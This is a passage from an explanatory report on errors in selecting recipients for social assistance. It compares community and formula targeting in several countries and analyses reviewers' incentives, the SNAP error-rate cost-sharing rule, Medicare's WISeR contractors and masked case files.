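Alatas and colleagues found that elite capture, in which local leaders or their associates take benefits meant for others, did not explain the difference. They concluded that communities had a different concept of poverty. In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010) reported that the community lists matched how villagers ranked one another and how they saw their own position more closely than they matched spending per person. Villagers were also more satisfied with the community methods.

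Communities do not always prefer to choose recipients themselves. *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison by Premand and Schnitzer in Niger, where people who received nothing found selection by formula more acceptable than selection by the community. The program's benefits were also slightly larger when recipients were selected by formula.

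Abay and colleagues cite a study of village chiefs who distributed agricultural subsidies in Malawi (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) as evidence that leaders may choose recipients by how much each person would gain. Fertilizer, for example, may do more for a family with land and a healthy worker than for a poorer family with neither. If the program is meant for the poorest, a chief who gives fertilizer to the first family makes an inclusion error, but he may still have made good use of it.

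*How Much Do Our Neighbors Really Know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo 2022) casts doubt on a common reason agencies want local reviewers, which is that neighbors should notice a lost job or a failed harvest long before the next survey. As Abay and colleagues summarize the study, community targeting may be better at identifying long-term poverty than short-term distress. A formula based on housing and assets should also capture long-term poverty best, so neighbors may know least about the short-term distress that the agency is missing.

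### Error rates in Bangladesh and Togo

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared more methods on the same households. They worked in southern Bangladesh with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, on a program for the poorest 21 percent. They surveyed 5,006 households to measure consumption. In each of 180 neighborhoods, 12 to 25 residents then met to identify the 20 percent of households with the lowest socioeconomic status. Each of those households would receive a small payment.

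The researchers also tested a proxy means test and a model that predicts consumption from mobile phone records. In a separate exercise, they asked people privately how well off they and some of their neighbors were. For Togo they had data on the formula and the phone model, but no community selection:

| Method | Poor households missed, Bangladesh | Poor households missed, Togo |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy means test** | 48% | 37% |
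| **Phone records** | 68% | 50% |
| **Private ratings by residents** | 69% | Not tested |
| **Community meeting** | 74% | Not tested |
| **Random choice** | 79% | 71% |

The table also gives the inclusion errors. Each method in these comparisons selected as many households as there were poor ones (21 percent in Bangladesh, 29 percent in Togo), so for every poor household it missed, it selected one that was not poor. In Bangladesh, for example, 74 percent of the households on the community lists were not among the poorest.

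The community meetings did only a little better than chance. Of the households they listed, 26 percent were poor, compared with 21 percent of all households. In the earlier example's terms, *t*/*f* was about 1.3, the same as when half of the neighbors say "poor" regardless. The residents may still have been honest, since limited knowledge or a different idea of poverty would produce the same ratio.

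Aiken and colleagues also tested whether community knowledge could improve the formula's list, which is closer to what a reviewer does. They replaced varying numbers of the least poor households on the formula's list with the poorest households that only the community had chosen. They also added the community rankings to the formula as an input. Neither method made the list more accurate. Private ratings did improve the list based on phone records by a few percentage points, so local knowledge may be more useful when the score is weak.

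These tests combined the rankings mechanically. A reviewer might do better by changing only the few cases in which she knows something unusual. The private ratings offer slight support for this, because the correlation with a household's consumption was 0.32 for ratings from neighbors who were confident in their knowledge of the household, compared with 0.23 for ratings from all neighbors.

The comparison also favors the formula. The researchers fitted it to consumption data from three quarters of the surveyed households and tested it on the rest, so its data were recent and came from the same place. They call this a best case. A real agency may use a formula fitted years earlier, and applicants may have learned which answers help them qualify. Even so, the gap between 48 and 74 percent is large, and the order was the same when the researchers looked for the poorest households within each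 neighborhood.

The meetings to gather community knowledge cost $2.33 per household, plus training and equipment, while collecting data for the formula, a proxy means test, cost $1.25. But the $1.25 was unusually low, since the median cost of such a test in the literature is $4.00.

### Ethiopian leaders with real money to distribute

Abay and colleagues had local leaders choose the beneficiaries in every village and varied the conditions under which they chose, whereas the experiments above varied who chose. In each of 180 Ethiopian villages, a committee of six ranked 20 households by need and divided a one-time sum among them. The committee typically included a village official, an elder, a religious leader, a teacher or extension worker, and representatives of women and young people. More than half of the members had helped select aid recipients before.

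The researchers randomly assigned the villages to four groups. In the first, the committees divided an imaginary 20,000 birr (about $360) using five set criteria, such as difficulty getting enough food, few assets, or losses from conflict or drought. The second and third groups used the same criteria to divide real money, 20,000 birr in the second and 10,000 birr in the third. The fourth group divided a real 20,000 birr using its own criteria. All committees could decide how many households to help and how much to give each.

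To measure errors, the researchers compared the committees' choices with the national poverty line, using consumption surveys from 2019 and from late 2023, shortly after the payments. Each cell in the last two columns gives the 2019 figure first:

| Committee's task | Villages | Households chosen | Poor households left out | Non-poor households included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imaginary 20,000 birr, set criteria** | 53 | 81% | 16% / 13% | 80% / 77% |
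| **Real 10,000 birr, set criteria** | 42 | 72% | 25% / 22% | 70% / 73% |
| **Real 20,000 birr, set criteria** | 41 | 80% | 20% / 11% | 80% / 79% |
| **Real 20,000 birr, own criteria** | 44 | 85% | 7% / 6% | 82% / 85% |

The committees left out few poor households because they gave money to most households. When given 20,000 real birr and set criteria, they chose 80 percent of the households that were poor by the 2019 measure and 80 percent of the others, which is no better than choosing at random. They look more selective by the 2023 measure, choosing 89 percent of the poor and 79 percent of the rest.

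Abay and colleagues suggest that the leaders feared trouble with the people they left out. The effect is similar to that of the neighbors who say "poor" regardless of what they believe. A generous reviewer's report can be as uninformative as a corrupt reviewer's, though generosity mostly causes inclusion errors.

**Discretion.** Committees that set their own criteria left out 7 percent of poor households, compared with 20 percent under the set criteria. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on consumption data that were four years old. With 2023 consumption data, the figures are 6 and 11 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2023 data are more recent, but the payments could have affected what households consumed. Discretion probably helped some poor households, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

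Leaders with discretion were also more likely to include households with more battles nearby. The researchers take this as a sign that discretion lets leaders respond to shocks. However, they measured battles within 15 kilometers of each home, so households in the same village had much the same exposure. The result is therefore better evidence about differences between villages than about whether leaders found the worst-affected families within a village.

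**Budget size.** Halving the budget reduced payments much more than it reduced the number of recipients. The share of households chosen fell by about 8 percentage points, while the average payment to those chosen fell by 43 percent, from about 1,160 birr to 670. The table doesn't show most of this cut because it counts a household as included whatever it receives. If 1,160 birr was the right amount for a poor family, nearly all of the poor families on the smaller budget got too little.

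Using real money made no clear difference to either error rate, but it did affect whom the leaders favored and how much they kept for themselves.

### Favoritism

Before the committees made their choices, Abay and colleagues recorded which households belonged to the village leadership, were related to it, or were family or friends of the committee, and combined this information into an index of connection. When the committees had 20,000 real birr to distribute under set criteria, a household one standard deviation higher on the index was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to receive money.

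That advantage disappeared when the money was imaginary or the budget was only 10,000 birr. A trial run without payments could therefore make a committee look fairer than it would be in practice.

More surprisingly, leaders who set their own criteria seem to have favored their connections less than leaders who were given the researchers' criteria. The evidence is clearer for the amounts people received than for who was selected. The change in amount associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in connection was 64 to 71 birr lower when leaders set their own criteria. The researchers suggest that leaders can use written rules to justify favoritism when nobody checks whether they followed them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't include a group in which someone checked.

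An advantage of 4 or 5 points is modest, and these committees could favor a cousin without dropping anyone else. In a program with places for only one household in five, adding the cousin would displace another family. The smaller-budget result suggests that scarcity may restrain leaders, but those committees could still add names by cutting the payments. The experiment therefore can't show how much favoritism would occur under a strict quota.

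### What committees kept for themselves

The Ethiopian committees could also keep up to 10 percent of the budget for "administrative costs". Abay, Berhane and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives, Administrative Capture and Preference Aggregation in Community-Based Targeting*, analyze these decisions. Each leader first proposed a share without consulting the others, and then the six agreed on a binding figure:

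| Committee's task | Average private proposal | Group decision | Groups that took the full 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imaginary 20,000 birr, set criteria** | 5.9% | 6.5% | 45% |
| **Real 10,000 birr, set criteria** | 6.9% | 8.4% | 81% |
| **Real 20,000 birr, set criteria** | 8.3% | 9.6% | 93% |
| **Real 20,000 birr, own criteria** | 7.4% | 9.0% | 84% |

The committees kept more when the money was real and when there was more of it. The slightly lower figure for groups with their own criteria could be due to chance. On average, the committees kept about 1,460 birr. The researchers estimated that phoning the recipients would cost about 95 birr and traveling to them about 160. Each leader had also received 300 birr for taking part. The rules allowed the committees to keep the money, so this is not evidence that they would have stolen it.

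The group decisions were higher than the average private proposal in every row, and the difference was larger with real money. In the villages with real money, the highest private proposal best predicted the group's decision, and the members who had proposed the least ended up furthest from it. With imaginary money, the highest proposal had no clear influence, and proposals nearer the middle mattered more.

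The 10 percent limit makes this finding harder to interpret. When nearly every group takes the maximum, the member who proposed it will look influential even if he had no more influence than anyone else. In the group with the largest real budget and set criteria, no single member's proposal clearly predicted the result. The increase from private to group decisions is the more reliable finding.

These decisions concerned the leaders' own share, and the researchers did not compare private and group choices of recipients in the same way. Still, an agency should not assume that a panel of reviewers will be more honest than a single reviewer when its members can gain from the decision. The Colorado child-protection teams also decided in groups, but their members had no money to divide. The AEA RCT Registry, an economists' register of experiments, describes a follow-on trial in 181 Ethiopian villages.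 The trial is designed to test whether publishing the committee's choices and letting potential recipients review them reduces errors and the amount leaders keep.

### Who decides what need means

When a community's list disagrees with a consumption survey, its members may know too little, favor their friends, or define need differently. The error rate doesn't show which of these is the cause, but the remedy depends on it. An agency could look for better-informed reviewers if the problem is knowledge, or supervise reviewers or pay for truthful reports if it is favoritism. If the definitions differ, the agency has to decide which one to use.

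Good evidence shows that definitions of need differ. When Ethiopian leaders set their own criteria, a lack of able-bodied household members made up 13 percent of the main reasons they gave for payments, and a large household made up 7 percent. Neither was among the prescribed criteria. In Bangladesh, community meetings were more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers, even after the researchers accounted for consumption. A widow who spends slightly more than the poverty line but has nobody to help if she falls ill may well be needier than a neighbor just below it.

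The consumption standard also depends on how household size is taken into account. Dividing spending by the number of people in a household can make a large family look poorer than it feels, because children eat less than adults and the whole family shares housing. The Bangladesh formula strongly favored large households, but the community meetings did not. However, Aiken and colleagues' main results held when they counted each child as less than one adult.

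However, a different definition of poverty can be used to excuse any disagreement. The Ethiopian leaders' choices look highly selective by their own assessment of who was poor. When they allocated real money under the set criteria, 97 percent of the households they placed among the poorest got a payment, compared with 13 percent of those they placed among the richest. When households are ranked by 2019 consumption instead, 82 percent of the poorest fifth and 78 percent of the richest fifth got one. But the same leaders made both the assessment and the choices, so the first comparison mainly shows that they were consistent and can't show that their assessment was right.

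A fairer test uses a standard that comes from neither the committee nor the formula. In Bangladesh, the researchers asked households how they compared with others in their village. The community lists matched these answers slightly better than they matched consumption, but the formula matched the answers better than the lists did. The communities' different idea of poverty therefore explains only part of their poor results there.

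Favoritism does not convincingly explain the rest. The Bangladesh study found no sign that the meetings systematically left out ethnic minorities or socially isolated households, though unlike the Ethiopian study, it did not measure households' ties to the people at the meeting. Limited knowledge probably mattered more. The private ratings were more accurate than the meetings, so some knowledge may also have been lost in the public discussion. Secret voting might prevent that loss, but no money depended on the private ratings, and people may be more truthful when nothing is at stake.

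In Indonesia, the difference in definitions seems to explain more, and the loss of accuracy was small. A program there that wants villagers to accept its list might reasonably choose community selection. Community selection would be much harder to justify in the Bangladesh program, where the meetings missed about three quarters of the households the program meant to reach.

A reviewer in a program like SNAP has less room to use her own definition of eligibility. The law sets the income limits and deductions, so a caseworker who approves a struggling family above the limit makes an inclusion error, even if she has good reasons. Her knowledge of the family can help her establish facts, such as who lives in the home or how often someone gets paid, but it doesn't allow her to change the rule.

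### What an interview or home visit can add

Most officials have never met the applicant, so they have to get their information from an interview or a visit. The community studies don't test how well interviews and visits work, but the three conditions still apply.

An interview is most useful for questions that the form didn't ask or that the applicant misunderstood. The mother in the first section, whose fortnightly wage the caseworker entered as weekly, could correct the error by saying how often she is paid. An interview can also reveal why a number changed. For example, a bank balance may have jumped because of a loan from a relative, which the software could not recognize.

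But an applicant has a reason to present her case well, and an official who has just met her can't check her account against years of knowing her. If she says her hours have been cut, the official needs a pay stub or a call to her employer to confirm it. Without such a check, the interview could lead to selective adherence.

A home visit lets the official see some of the evidence for himself. With a proxy means test, however, the formula already includes much of what he sees, such as the roof, the rooms and the livestock. He can correct a false or outdated entry, which may change the score a great deal, but if the entries are right, checking them adds no new information. He may need to ask about circumstances the formula leaves out, such as a bedridden husband or a flooded field, because they are easy to miss on a short visit.

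Visits also cost money, so they are most useful where they could change a decision. Suppose an official, like the honest neighbor, judges correctly 70 percent of the time, and the agency pays households that are more than 50 percent likely to be poor. If he reports that a household is poor, a prior probability of 40 percent would rise to 61 percent, and the agency would now pay. A prior probability of 5 percent would rise only to 11 percent, so the visit would not change the decision.

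That favors visiting households near the cutoff, if the scores come from correct data. But a family may score 5 percent only because someone entered 20 cows instead of 2, and an agency that visits only borderline cases would never find the mistake.

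## What reviewers and agencies are rewarded and punished for

A reviewer may know enough to reach the right decision and still not make it. In the Polish job centers, a third of the employees surveyed left most of the results they doubted unchanged. One reason is that reviewers can face much worse consequences for one kind of mistake than for the other. An overpayment may lead to an audit finding and an awkward talk with a supervisor, while a wrongly denied applicant may leave without complaining.

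### The approval threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is eligible. Let *A* be what a wrongful approval costs the reviewer and *D* what a wrongful denial costs her, counting only her own trouble and not the applicant's or the taxpayer's. If she approves, she expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *A*. If she denies, she expects to lose *p* × *D*. She approves only when the first is smaller, which means

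*p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*)

If the penalty for a wrongful approval, *A*, equals the penalty for a wrongful denial, *D*, a reviewer approves anyone who is more likely eligible than not. If *A* is nine times *D*, she approves only applicants who are more than 90 percent likely to be eligible. If 100 applicants each have an 80 percent chance of being eligible, she then denies them all, including the 80 or so who qualify.

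She may reach this threshold without any hostility to applicants, because *A* and *D* depend on how often each kind of mistake is discovered as well as on the reprimand that follows. If the reprimand is the same for both, but the agency's audits uncover 18 percent of wrongful approvals while appeals uncover 2 percent of wrongful denials, *A* is nine times *D*. If audits and appeals uncovered the same share of each, the threshold would fall back to 50 percent.

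The same reasoning applies to benefit amounts. A caseworker unsure whether to allow a medical deduction can allow it and risk an overpayment or refuse it and risk an underpayment. With a 90 percent threshold, she will refuse many deductions that households should have received.

### When checking is worth the reviewer's time

The reviewer can also look further before deciding, for instance by calling an employer. If a check takes her time *c* and settles the question with probability *d*, it is worth her while only when

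*d* × (the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *A* and *p* × *D*) > *c*

The smaller of the two is what she expects to lose if she decides without checking. In this example, a wrongful approval costs her 180 minutes of trouble, a wrongful denial costs 20, and a 12-minute check always settles the question:

| Chance of eligibility | Expected loss if she approves | Expected loss if she denies | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
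| **50%** | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | Denies without checking |
| **80%** | 36 minutes | 16 minutes | Checks |
| **90%** | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | Checks |
| **98%** | 3.6 minutes | 19.6 minutes | Approves without checking |

The reviewer checks only applicants whose chance of eligibility is between 60 and about 93 percent. She doesn't check those at 50 percent, where she would learn the most, because a denial takes little of her time even if it is wrong. If a wrongful denial also took 180 minutes of her time, she would check everyone between about 7 and 93 percent.

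A case quota raises *c*. If she has to stay late to make up the time, the 12-minute check may feel like 24. Since a check can never save her more than 18 minutes in this example, she would then stop checking and deny everyone below 90 percent.

Having to justify an override changes how sure the reviewer must be that an applicant is eligible before she approves. If the software recommends denial and an override requires a 10-minute form, she approves only when she is more than 95 percent sure. If the form takes 20 minutes or more, she never overrides a denial. When the software recommends approval, she has to fill out the 10-minute form to deny, so her threshold for approving falls to 85 percent. The paperwork favors the software's recommendation whether it is right or wrong. An agency adds to this effect if it excuses mistakes made by following the software.

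### Do people check when they gain nothing?

In the model, reviewers care only about themselves, which is too pessimistic. Paoli (2025), in *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions*, registered an experiment in which reviewers can pay to intervene on behalf of others. Workers do a task and are then paired at random. One worker in each pair gets extra money, either for doing better or by luck, and a person or an AI model decides whether to redistribute it. A reviewer sees the resulting split and who chose it, but not whether the inequality came from merit or luck. She can accept the split, or pay a small fee to find out and then change the split. The money goes to the workers, so she gains nothing by paying.

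The plan was for 300 Americans to review eight splits each. Paoli has since reported the main finding in the registration of a second study, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026). Reviewers intervened in 32.6 percent of cases. They were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule a person, and their beliefs about how the AI decided made no difference. The summary gives no margin of error for the comparison between AI and human decisions, so it is unclear how large a difference the result rules out.

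In the second study, reviewers know from the start whether the inequality came from merit or luck. They can pay $0.30 to switch between an unequal split ($4 and nothing) and an equal one ($2 each). The fee now pays for the switch rather than for information, so it works more like the form a caseworker fills in to override a decision. Paoli registered the study in August 2026, and the registration describes the plan but reports no results.

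So some people will give up money to correct a decision about strangers. But these reviewers made only eight choices each and paid a small fee to intervene. A caseworker makes hundreds of decisions, and each check takes time she owes to other applicants. The experiment also had no wrong answers, because people disagree about what is fair.

### The SNAP cost-sharing rule

A state agency has its own *A* and *D*, and the 2025 federal budget law raised *A* a great deal. States already had to write a corrective plan when their payment error rate (PER) was too high, and paid penalties if it stayed high for two years, as No Kid Hungry (2026), an anti-hunger campaign, explains. Under the new rule, a state's error rate also determines how much it pays toward the benefits themselves. Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025) sets out the steps:

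| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| **Below 6%** | 0% |
| **6% to 7.99%** | 5% |
| **8% to 9.99%** | 10% |
| **10% or more** | 15% |

The payments begin in October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028. For that year, a state can use its error rate from either 2025 or 2026. From 2029, a state's share depends on its error rate three years earlier. Based on the 2025 rates, Brookings counts 35 states that may have to pay in 2028, 13 of them at the full 15 percent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates the total bill at roughly $9 billion, according to KCUR's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026).

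States also have less federal money to spend on accuracy. Under the change described in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the federal share of administrative costs, including the cost of staff who review cases, fell from 50 to 25 percent in October 2026, the start of fiscal year 2027.

States with the highest SNAP error rates get more time to pay. The delay applies if a state's error rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20 percent, meaning a rate of about 13.3 percent or more. A rate that high in 2025 delays payment until fiscal year 2029, and one in 2026 delays it until 2030. FRAC (2025) traces this exception to Senate Republicans' need for the vote of Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Alaska, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and the District of Columbia qualified on their 2025 rates, according to OPB's *How a high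 error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).

Under this exception, a state can be worse off for lowering its error rate. Florida did not qualify in 2025, but its unofficial rate for fiscal year 2026 averaged 14.61 percent through May, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). If the final rate is that high, Florida won't pay until fiscal year 2030, a delay it would have lost by cutting the rate to 12 percent.

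By early December 2026, Congress had not postponed the rule for everyone. KMUW's *A Farm Bill needs rural and urban support* (2026) reports that a Senate committee passed a farm bill in September without the changes Democrats wanted, after disputes that included efforts to delay parts of the 2025 law. Latina Lista's *If Food Security Is National Security, Why Is Trump Handing the Bill* (2026), an opinion piece that cites Fortune, says Republicans offered a one-year delay and Democrats demanded at least two years. KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026) reports that twenty-one attorneys general have asked the incoming Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, to drop the penalties or postpone them for two years.

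### What the rule penalizes

The best argument for the rule is that it treats underpayments and overpayments alike. A state that corrects a $100 monthly underpayment lowers its error rate by as much as one that stops a $100 monthly overpayment. An agency under pressure to lower its error rate could therefore end up paying some households more.

Most of the gain comes from finding overpayments, because overpaid dollars outnumber underpaid ones by about seven to one. Correcting an underpayment also raises benefits, and the state may have to pay up to 15 cents of each added dollar.

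The rule does not penalize wrongful denials at all. They aren't in the PER, and the separate rate that covers them, the CAPER, plays no part in the cost-sharing formula. A state can even lower its PER by losing households whose benefits are hard to calculate. In an invented state, households with steady incomes receive $70 million, with errors of 5 percent, and households with changing wages receive $30 million, with errors of 20 percent. Extra paperwork then drives away half of the second group:

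| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Total benefits** | $100 million | $85 million |
| **Payment errors** | $9.5 million | $6.5 million |
| **Payment error rate** | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| **State's share of benefits** | $10 million | $4.25 million |

The state's bill falls by more than half, even though it has corrected no mistakes in the remaining cases. If most of the people who left were eligible, they lose far more than the state saves.

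The steps can also make small differences in error rates very expensive. Arizona's 2025 rate of 10.8 percent would cost it $223 million, and KJZZ reports that the state expects to lower the rate only to 8 percent, which would still cost nearly $150 million. Each step thus costs Arizona nearly $75 million. At exactly 8 percent, the state could save that much by cutting its rate by a hundredth of a point, but going from 7.9 to 6.1 percent would save nothing more. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that an increase of a tenth of a point would have taken Nebraska across the 6 percent line.

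Chance can produce changes of that size, because auditors estimate the rate from a sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that this alone will make states' shares vary considerably from year to year. If a state's true rate were always 7 percent and its estimate had a standard error of one point, its measured rate would be below 6 percent in about one year in six, and it would owe nothing. In about one year in six, the measured rate would be 8 percent or more, and the state would owe at least 10 percent of its benefits. A cautious state might therefore aim well below 6 percent, which would put even more pressure on caseworkers.

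### How states have responded

Some states are responding as the law's supporters hoped. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) cites an Urban Institute and APHSA survey that found states are investing in training, quality checks and new technology. The article's subtitle wrongly describes every payment error as money for someone who didn't qualify. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (2026), Romina Boccia and Turman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that a delay would let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers for their mistakes.

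The investments include AI systems that scan applications. States were spending millions of dollars on these systems by November 2026, according to Marketplace, and Blake names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the buyers. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor to use machine learning to find and correct wrong decisions, and required monthly reports on the state's error rate.

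Florida's latest error rates cover cases through May, before the state signed its contract for the tool in September, so they don't measure the tool's effect. They therefore don't support WLRN's suggestion that the effort seems to have backfired because the error rate has kept rising.

A tool that compares pay stubs with benefit calculations could find underpayments as easily as overpayments. How the state uses the flags depends on its incentives. ACLU attorney Phil Mayer told Michigan Public that using AI in benefit decisions is particularly concerning where the agency has "incentives to deny the benefits in error". Such an agency has less reason to investigate a false flag that delays or blocks a correct payment, because the recipient's loss doesn't raise the agency's payment error rate (PER).

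Arizona has cut its SNAP rolls the most. The number of people enrolled has fallen by half, or nearly 500,000, including about 200,000 children, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance*. One mother of four needed eight months to get her benefits back after they lapsed. Outside a Phoenix office, a man called the number he had been given for his interview, heard a recording about high call volume, and was cut off.

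It is hard to say how much of this comes from the cost-sharing rule. The state increased its vetting in response to the 2025 law, and KJZZ reports that the state cited its error rate when it cut people off. But the agency had also lost staff, and the same law tightened work requirements and other eligibility rules. It is also unclear whether the cuts made payments more accurate. The error rate rose from 8.8 percent before the law to 10.8 percent in 2025, but much of that year came before the law took effect, and the agency expects later rates to be lower.

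The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* estimates that average monthly participation fell nationally by about 4.5 million people in fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had predicted a drop of 2.8 million, assuming that cost sharing would have no effect before 2028. The center thinks the gap most likely arose because states are already putting up barriers to lower their error rates. It points out that about 2 million of the people who lost food assistance are children, whom the new eligibility limits did not target.

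This inference is reasonable, but the gap of 1.7 million is between an outcome and a forecast, so some of it could come from work requirements that removed more people than the CBO expected, or from offices with too few staff to process renewals. Comparing similarly staffed states just above and just below a payment step would give better evidence.

Older research supports the center's concern. Kabbani and Wilde (2003), in *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program*, studied states that made households prove their eligibility more often during the 1990s, when the federal government was penalizing high error rates. More frequent checks lowered error rates but reduced participation. Participation is an imperfect measure of wrongful denials, since some of those who left would have been ineligible. But a working parent who has to bring in new pay stubs every few months may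 also give up benefits she is entitled to.

Pressure to lower error rates can also distort their measurement. In 2017, the US Justice Department announced that Virginia and Wisconsin would each pay about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their audits to report fewer errors while the federal government was paying bonuses for low rates. Reason cites the 2013 national error rate of 3.2 percent as if states could simply return to it, but some of the low figures from those years may reflect lenient auditors more than careful caseworkers.

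There is some evidence on the other side. A New Jersey official said the state had cut its error rate from 14 to just under 7 percent in one year, according to a report in the trade publication Agri-Pulse, relayed by Latina Lista. The figure doesn't show how many eligible people the state turned away in the process. South Dakota at least shows that a state can keep both its payment error rate (PER) and its case and procedural error rate (CAPER) low.

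A state could also avoid the bill by leaving SNAP. According to KCUR, the CBO expects the higher costs could lead states to change benefits or eligibility, or to drop the program. Better review of individual cases would not help eligible families in a state that left SNAP.

### Contractors paid from savings

A government can create an even stronger incentive to deny by paying contractors a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, is testing this in six states from 2026 to 2031 through its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, and receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for performance. WISeR concerns whether Medicare covers a service, not whether a person is eligible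 for benefits, but a benefit agency could pay contractors the same way.

When a company denies a request as outside Medicare's coverage rules, a licensed clinician must make the final decision. In the threshold model, this requirement should lower the threshold for approval, because a denial takes up a clinician's time and an approval doesn't. How much protection it gives depends on the clinician's incentives. If the company pays by the case, or keeps the clinicians who uphold the most denials, the clinician has little reason to spend long on a file.

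Taking back a contractor's fee after a successful appeal does little to discourage wrongful refusals if few people appeal. For example, a contractor that keeps 10 percent of savings earns $1,000 when it wrongly refuses a $10,000 payment. If 5 percent of wrongly refused people appeal and win, and the contractor returns its fee each time, it still keeps $950 per wrongful refusal on average. To cancel the gain, it would have to lose a total of $20,000 on each reversal.

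Medicare's recovery auditors, contractors who look for mistakes in claims that Medicare has already paid, have somewhat better incentives. They must return their fee if an appeal overturns their finding, and they also earn a fee for underpayments they identify. A benefit agency could pay for underpayments too, but a contractor who reviews only current recipients would still have no reason to look for people the agency had wrongly turned away.

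### Paying neighbors for honest reports

Community reviewers often gain by helping people they know, as the Ethiopian committees did when the money was real. An agency usually can't simply check their reports and pay for the accurate ones, because it asks them for information it doesn't have itself.

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested a way around this in Amravati, India. They asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses to rank others in their neighborhood by qualities such as how much each would profit from a cash grant. The researchers then gave $100 grants to a random third of the owners. The average return was 9.4 percent a month, but it was between 24 and 30 percent for owners whose peers had ranked them in the top third.

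They were less honest when their answers could affect who got the money. The researchers countered this by paying some of them under a rule called the robust Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honest reports without anyone checking the facts. Its simplest form, applied to the question of whether a household is poor, works like this:

1. Each neighbor answers yes or no and predicts what share of the others will say yes.
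2. To score the first neighbor's answer, the program takes a second neighbor's prediction, *y*. It raises *y* if the first said yes and lowers it if she said no, in both cases by the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*.
3. The program compares the result with a third neighbor's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The first neighbor earns 1 minus the square of the gap. She also earns money for the accuracy of her own prediction.

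Say the second neighbor predicts that 40 percent will answer yes. The program moves this to 80 percent if the first says yes and to zero if she says no. Her earnings then depend on the third neighbor:

| First neighbor's answer | Third says yes | Third says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| **No** | 0 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the third neighbor says yes, answering yes earns 0.36 + 0.6*q* on average, and answering no earns 1 − *q*. Yes earns more when *q* is above 40 percent, which is the second neighbor's prediction. If the first neighbor has seen the family skip meals, she has evidence that the prediction left out, and the third may well have noticed something similar, so she should put *q* above 40 percent and answer yes. If she has seen signs that the family is comfortable, she should put *q* below 40 percent and answer no. In both cases the honest answer earns more,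 provided that the others are honest and the neighbors start from similar expectations.

In Amravati, the payments made the reports more accurate. But the owners were judging business prospects. Neighbors may know less about poverty, as the village meetings in Bangladesh suggest, and paying them to be honest doesn't help if they have nothing useful to report.

The reward also has to outweigh the gain from lying. In the example, a neighbor who believes *q* is 30 percent but answers yes to help her cousin gives up 0.16 of a unit, or 16 cents if a unit is a dollar. That loss could be enough to deter her if her answer rarely decides the outcome, but probably not if it could get her cousin a year of benefits.

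Neighbors could also defeat the rule by agreeing beforehand to call everyone poor. Each would then correctly predict the others' answers and collect the full payment.

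## Anonymity and the visibility of reviewers' decisions

A neighbor may also give a false report out of fear. If she says the village chief's cousin isn't poor, and the chief finds out, a small payment for honesty won't make up for the trouble. Anonymity could protect her, but people use the word for three different arrangements, which affect errors differently.

An agency can hide the applicant's identity from the reviewer by removing names, addresses and other identifying details from the file. This could reduce exclusion errors caused by prejudice and inclusion errors caused by favoritism. But it could increase both kinds of error when the reviewer would have recognized the household and known facts that the file leaves out.

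An agency can hide the reviewer's identity from the applicant or the community. A reviewer whom nobody can threaten or plead with is less likely to approve an ineligible family under pressure. But applicants can't complain about a careless reviewer they can't identify, so wrongful denials could rise.

Finally, an agency can hide a reviewer's choices from her colleagues and supervisors. The effect depends on which choices they would disapprove of. In an office where people fear overpayments, a reviewer whose choices are secret would probably approve more doubtful cases, which would reduce exclusion errors but increase inclusion errors.

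### Masked case files

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in a large American district attorney's office that initially hid identifying details from prosecutors. Software replaced race, hair and eye color, names, places and police officers' names in each incident report with neutral labels such as "Victim 1". A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, including any photos and video, and made the final decision. Prosecutors who changed their decision had to explain why.

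The masking worked fairly well. A member of the research team read pairs of masked reports, one of which involved a Black suspect, and identified that report about 70 percent of the time. A model given only the alleged offense did so 63 percent of the time, and one given the unmasked file did so 92 percent of the time. However, a model trained on the masked reports reached 75 percent, so some clues to the suspect's race remained.

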